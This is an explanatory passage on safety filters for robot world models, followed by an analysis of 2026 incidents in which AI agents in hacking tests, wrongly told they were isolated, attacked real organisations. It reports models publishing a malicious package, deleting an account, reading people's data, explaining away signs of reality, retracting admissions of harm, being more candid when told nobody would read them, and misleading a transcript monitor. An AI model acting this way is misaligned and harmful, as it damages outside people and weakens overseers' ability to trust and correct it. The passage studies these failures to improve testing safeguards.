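In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the team disturbed the world model. This was partly because it stalled, and the new method completed more runs. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is less harmful than a broken vase. That is true of this task, but a stalled machine can be dangerous elsewhere.

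Their method also reacts only after an error has appeared, which would be too late for the car on snow. The search makes it slower too, at about 40 milliseconds per step compared with 18 or less for the other filters, though that was fast enough for 15 steps a second.

### Recovery actions missing from the calibration data

The limit q_max is valid only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal concede that their filter can violate this assumption. When the filter intervenes, the recovery policy may make movements that the recorded runs do not contain, such as pulling the arm back from a half-tipped vase. The world model may predict these movements badly, and nobody has measured the size of the errors.

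In the simulated task, q_max, the cap on the radius, was 2.0. Suppose the errors during a retreat are around 3. The adaptive bound would grow to match them, but the cap holds the radius at 2, so every step of the retreat is a miss. If retreats fill half of a 200-step run, the miss rate is at least 50 per cent, above the theorem's limit of 38.5 per cent. The radius is then too small during the recovery, and the filter may return control to the ordinary policy too soon.

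Designers could recalculate q_max from new runs recorded with the filter on. But the new q_max would change when the filter intervenes, which would change the runs again. They would have to repeat this until the results stopped changing, which is not guaranteed to happen. Removing the cap would restore the adaptive guarantee, but the filter might then stop the robot because of scenes that cannot occur.

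UNISafe reduces this problem because its recovery policy learns to favor actions on which the ensemble's predictions agree, and these actions tend to resemble the training data. Its threshold is still valid only if new runs resemble the recorded ones.

### Whether a model's own signals reveal its errors

A safety filter could act before the robot moved if the world model's outputs reliably showed when its predictions were wrong. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides good evidence that they often do. The study trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals. One decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original state. Another repeats a prediction with different random noise and compares the results. All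 three signals correlated with prediction quality at about 0.8 in absolute value, and the errors were concentrated in situations with little data.

The signals were also useful for choosing new data. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the model scored 0.33 after training on 50 runs per task collected by seeking high values of the first signal, and 0.23 after training on 50 runs of random actions. It scored 0.36 after training on expert runs. However, Hansen and Wang measured the correlation on new recordings of the training tasks, and they ran all the experiments in simulation.

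Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to estimate its confidence in each small part of a predicted image. The model gave low confidence to a carrot that appeared from nowhere in a robot's gripper, and in tests with a real arm it also marked errors under unfamiliar lighting. But the correlation between confidence and error was weak, between −0.13 and −0.37, and the theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in training. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector that also locates errors in individual parts of a scene and then tries to correct them.

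*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It tests the type of predictor used in the Jenga model on four simulated tasks, with predicted runs of 50 steps. When a run started in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the gap between the robot's predicted and actual states kept growing. The predicted runs had drifted back to familiar states, where the networks agreed. The model also predicted higher rewards than the robot would have received.

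These findings are compatible because disagreement is a fairly good sign of missing data for the next step but a poor measure of the error that accumulates over many steps. UNISafe's rule of keeping the worst moment of a path helps if the first unfamiliar step exceeds the threshold, but not if each step stays slightly below it while the errors add up, or if the dynamics have changed in a familiar place.

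Comparing predictions with new images catches some of these cases, but how well this works depends on the encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter treats both alike. If two Jenga towers look the same but one has a loose block, the prediction error may be zero until the block moves. A sensor outside the world model, such as one that measures the force on the gripper, could help, much as the wheel-slip check finally stopped the Cruise car.

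## AI agents that were told they were in a simulation

Engineers can check a robot's world model by comparing its predictions with the next camera image. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. It usually has no separate world model. People describe its situation to it in words, and the description can be wrong. In 2026, agents from several companies broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests.

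Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses four such incidents involving the company's Claude models. Each model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking skills before releasing it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by the testing company Irregular, connected to the internet.

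| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's data | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
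| Internal research model | Entered one outside organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the first three incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It discovered the fourth in August. By the end of July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

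### One false premise, two lost protections

The testers' safety argument had three steps:

1. The test network is isolated from the internet.
2. Everything the model can attack is therefore part of the exercise, and its actions harm nobody outside.
3. The model may therefore attack as aggressively as it can, without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

The testers treated isolation as the safe condition, assuming it would make every action harmless and they would not need to judge actions one by one. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic conceded that testing without safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The testers had also not told the models which systems were off limits, because there seemed to be nothing else to reach on an isolated network.

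The models' instructions contained the same premise, that they had no internet access. Mythos 5 and the research model similarly concluded that anything they could reach had to be simulated, so attacking it was harmless. A model's reluctance to attack real organisations should have been a second protection if the isolation failed. But the sentence about internet access weakened that reluctance, so both protections depended on the same configuration.

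### How the models treated signs of reality

Mythos 5 soon reached PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and wrote that the site's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It took the computers' 2026 date as evidence that the scene was staged. When outside systems installed its package, it described them as scripted participants in the exercise.

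Anthropic tested whether the model could have interpreted these signs correctly. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, and they rated 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted results this way in only 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also interrupted copies of the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The copies acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after the model had settled on publishing the package, but in hardly any by the time it published.

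Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to this plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before. Telling the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 per cent of replays.

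The research model lost its target machine when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and, unlike Mythos 5, ran tests to find out whether the internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived implausibly fast, and the model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Separate copies of the model judged 66 per cent of the same evidence to be signs that the internet was real, compared with 31 per cent for the original during the run. The original later recognised a real company's name and stopped, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But in replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time.

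Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company's website was real but mistakenly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference because the model already knew this. It needed to know what it was allowed to do. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the system from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

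### Recklessness without concealment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever interpretation allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk serious harm in order to finish the task.

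The second charge is easier to prove because it depends less on what a model believed. In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing the exercise gains 1 point and attacking a real organisation loses 1,000. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the probability that the target is real is below about 0.1 per cent, so even the model's lower estimate would not have justified the attack.

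Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is reassuring about the models' actions but doesn't show that their answers were fully candid. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that nobody overseeing the run would read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Methods for interpreting the model's internal activity also gave weak signs that it had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic was assessing its own products. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

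Anthropic could not find a single cause in the training. It suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. It also regrets not training Mythos 5 on exercises in which the task is deliberately impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure.

### Meta, Google and two cases without a false premise

Meta confirmed on 5 August 2026 that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

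Google followed on 18 September, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). Its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test by Irregular. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July but decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Neither company's statements show whether its models thought their targets were simulations.

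One supplier's mistakes thus affected three developers whose tests might otherwise have seemed independent. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

Correct information about internet access would not have prevented every incident that summer. The OpenAI models whose case prompted Anthropic's search had started in a genuinely isolated environment and broken out through a previously unknown flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

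### How far the comparison with control systems goes

In earlier accidents, Hitomi's software rejected correct star-tracker data because the data contradicted its false attitude estimate, and Cruise's software responded to a collision it had misclassified. Mythos 5 similarly interpreted new evidence to fit a false premise and took actions that would have been harmless if the premise had been true.

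But the agents had no explicit transition model, computed safe set or disturbance bound. They had only a stated belief about their situation, which did not determine their actions in any fixed way. If engineers correct the friction value in a braking filter, the filter brakes earlier, whereas Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real and carried on at the same rate. Hitomi's software applied the same one-degree limit to every star reading, while Mythos 5's judgement of evidence shifted as it became more committed to its plan. Agents therefore need accurate information, but nobody can calculate from that information what they will do.

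### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them with new rules, which it also asked outside testers to adopt. Under these rules, testers should verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look elsewhere.

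Prompts should now state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if a misconfiguration gives the agent internet access. In Anthropic's own tests, a new runtime monitor blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

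The false premise that misleads an agent can also mislead its monitor. An older monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Newer models also behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot measure how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

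### Stopping, asking and undoing

Stopping should be easier for a software agent than for a drone, which may fall if it stops. An agent that issues no more commands starts no new intrusions, but it needs a working way to stop. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times before the run ended.

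In replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. When the model had just found that its target was down, it gave up within four steps every time. When it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40 per cent of replays. Reminders of the permitted scope also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. A rule stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little influence by the end.

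Asking a person helps if that person makes the decision. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised its attack, it always conceded that it had no permission. But when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after admitting some chance of real harm, the model stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time. More often, it withdrew the admission.

Some of the damage could not be undone. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Removing a package from PyPI does not delete installed copies or make leaked credentials secret again. Opus 4.7 had downloaded users' data and deleted an account, which the company could restore only if it had a backup.

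Once the package was public, stopping the agent was no longer a safe state, because other people's computers could keep installing it. Any intervention had to come before publication, just as the car on snow had to brake before a collision became unavoidable. An agent convinced that it is in a simulation would see publishing as reversible and have no reason to ask first, so the requirement to ask should depend on the type of action, regardless of what the agent believes about its surroundings.

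Such a rule would need a person to approve every publication, which is practical in a test but slow for agents that routinely publish software. A repository could instead inspect new packages before releasing them, but the inspection has to be isolated too. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware. One of those environments contained working credentials for the company's database, and the package sent them to Mythos 5.
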